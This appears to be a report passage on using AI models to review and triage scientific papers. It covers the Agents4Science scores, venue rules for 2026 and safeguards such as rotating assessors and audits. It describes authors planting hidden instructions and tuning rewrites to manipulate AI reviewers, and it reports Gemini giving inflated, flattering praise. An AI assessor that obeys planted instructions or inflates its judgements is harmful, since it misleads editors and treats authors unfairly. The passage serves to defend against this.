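Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewers are noisy and biased, and that some join collusion rings, groups that agree to favour one another's papers. They still prefer errors spread over many people to errors concentrated in one system. Their claim that human errors cancel out is too strong, because many reviewers share a preference for famous authors, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Their argument about gaming is stronger, because a collusion ring helps only its members, who have to trust one another, whereas any author can copy a rewriting prompt.

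They also object that nobody can show AI is less biased, because there is no true measure of a paper's quality. This is a good argument about importance and novelty, but it is weaker for correctness, where a tester can plant known errors and compare how well people and models find them.

### Two policy cases

Baumann and colleagues conclude that today's AI systems should not write reviews of papers. They make an exception for tasks whose results people can quickly verify, such as finding formatting errors or invented references. Before a conference deploys any AI tool in reviewing at scale, they want it to meet three requirements:

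- The tool has resisted attempts to manipulate it, including ordinary rewriting as well as hidden instructions.
- Its accuracy has been validated, with an acceptable rate of false alarms. They cite a rate of up to 35% for current error-finding tools as too high.
- The organisers publish the prompts, the model versions and how they use the output.

Meeting these requirements would not be enough to justify full automation. Baumann and colleagues see reviewing as one way a research community decides its own direction, so they want authors, reviewers and organisers to agree on how much of it to automate and who is accountable for failures. They would also put more effort into rewarding human reviewers. However, their requirements include no pass marks, so two conferences could get the same test results for a tool and reach opposite decisions about using it.

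King and Worthington start from the failings of human review, including long delays, high costs, self-serving reviewers and resistance to unorthodox findings. Because AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts in their comparisons, they think journals could use AI to publish faster and improve quality. They also hope AI reviewing would make the process less adversarial and better for editors, reviewers, authors and readers, but they acknowledge "concerning downsides".

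Both arguments can hold for the papers they draw on. King and Worthington studied drafts whose authors wanted advice, so their evidence is more relevant to private feedback. Baumann and colleagues studied papers rewritten to score higher, and their evidence matters more when the score counts. The hardest case is an unscored AI review that an editor reads before deciding, because it may contain better criticism than the editor would otherwise get but also praise based on the paper's framing.

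Banning AI might not keep it out of that editor's decision. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article on AI in journal reviewing, warns of "shadow AI", tools that reviewers and editors already use without oversight. A summary of the article recommends that journals use AI openly, for tasks whose results they can validate, and leave final judgements to people. It also recommends pilots that measure speed, the accuracy of decisions, reviewers' effort and the treatment of novel work. Authors would have a right to respond to AI reviews, which would help to catch false criticisms but not undeserved praise, because no author has a reason to dispute it.

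### AI triage at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, let AI reviewers decide which papers human experts would read (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). The organisers used past ICLR papers to refine the AI reviewers' instructions until the AI scores agreed better with human scores. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers after considering both the AI and human reviews.

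| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results. If Gemini scored nearly all of the 79 papers higher than the experts did, the experts' average was at most about 3.3, well below the 4.0 that papers needed to be sent to them. Hiding the AI reviews from the experts was a good decision because it made this gap visible.

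The procedure can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers stopped, because no expert read the other 174. Experts could have read a random 30 of them. If none of the 30 had deserved acceptance, the organisers could have concluded that at most about 10% of the 174, or 17 papers, did.

Bianchi and colleagues also ran two narrower checks. They searched for hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which was accepted. This search would not have found a paper with a tuned abstract. They also ran a reference checker, which flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of submissions.

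### Venue rules in 2026

Most venues restrict what reviewers may do with AI and don't supply AI reviews themselves. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules of 63 leading AI and language-processing conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule for reviewers | Conferences | Medical journals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI use prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
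| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 | 1 |

The two venues in the last row are AAAI 2026 and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*. Conferences that allow some uses mainly permit help with language. The journals put more emphasis on confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 that allow some uses forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript.

Under the more permissive of the two policies in ICML's *LLM Policy*, a reviewer may use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but may not ask it about strengths and weaknesses. This distinction between help and judgement is clear as written, but a summary can favour a paper as easily as a list of strengths can.

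For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows reviewers limited help from AI. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to submit their original, self-written assessment along with any exchanges with the model. An area chair can then see what changed. The rule depends on reviewers' honesty, since they can have a model write the "original" too.

AAAI is continuing with AI reviews for its 2027 conference. In the first phase, it supplements two reviews of each main-track paper with an AI-generated one that it calls "non-decisional". According to another AAAI page, this phase has three reviewers, and papers with sufficiently negative reviews are rejected without a chance for the authors to reply. The AI review has no vote, but it could still influence the people who decide, and authors whose papers are rejected in this phase can't correct it.

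### Publishing the prompt or keeping it secret

If a conference publishes its prompt and model version, outsiders can test the assessor for bias, reproduce its errors and check the organisers' claims. Authors can also run the assessor themselves and revise their papers until the score stops rising.

Secrecy gives only partial protection against this, because rewrites tuned to one model and prompt can still work on others. Li and colleagues worry that wealthier authors would have an advantage because they can afford longer searches. Secrecy could increase that advantage, because an author who doesn't know which assessor will be used can pay to test each rewrite on several models.

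Organisers could avoid some of the conflict by timing their disclosures. Before the deadline, they could publish the rules, the criteria and the test results, and give a few independent testers full access. After the decisions, they could publish the exact prompt and model version, then use a different configuration the next year. This proposal would leave outsiders unable to challenge a faulty prompt until it had affected a year of papers. An assessor that rejects papers or makes final decisions probably needs full disclosure in advance, because authors can lose so much. If publishing the prompt makes the assessor too easy to game, that is a reason not to give it such a role.

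Any tool that gives authors feedback should also differ from the one that scores their papers. Otherwise, the conference gives authors a way to practice gaming the scorer.

### Changing assessors, audits and retests

| Safeguard | Closest evidence from experiments | What goes beyond that evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing assessors | Tuned papers gain less from a model or prompt they were not tuned to | Drawing each paper's assessor at random from a pool |
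| Random human audits | Experts can measure how often an assessor's criticisms are wrong | Using the threat of an audit to deter authors |
| Retesting after an update | Results differ widely between models and prompts | A fixed retest that can suspend the system |

Suppose a conference picks one of three assessors at random for each paper, and a tuned paper gains 1.2 points from the assessor it was tuned to and 0.6 from each of the others. The expected gain then falls from 1.2 to 0.8, though an author who tunes the paper to all three could recover some of the lost gain. A random draw is also unfair, because models use the scale differently. At Agents4Science, the average scores of Gemini and GPT-5 were almost two points apart. Organisers would have to convert each assessor's scores to ranks before comparing papers, or have every assessor score every paper.

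Random audits are better for measuring the assessor than for catching authors who game it, because a well-rewritten paper looks normal to an expert. The most useful audit for triage gives a random sample of papers a full human review, whatever their AI score. It should continue for as long as the triage does, because authors adapt to the assessor over time.

Organisers should retest the assessor after any change to the model, the prompt or the software that converts the PDF. They can keep a private set of papers with planted errors, hidden instructions and rewrites, and run both the old and new versions on the whole set. If the rise in score after rewriting varies between papers with a standard deviation of one point, 100 pairs of original and rewritten papers are enough to estimate the average rise to within about 0.2 points. Organisers should decide beforehand which result would lead them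 to suspend the assessor, and keep enough human reviewers available to do without it.
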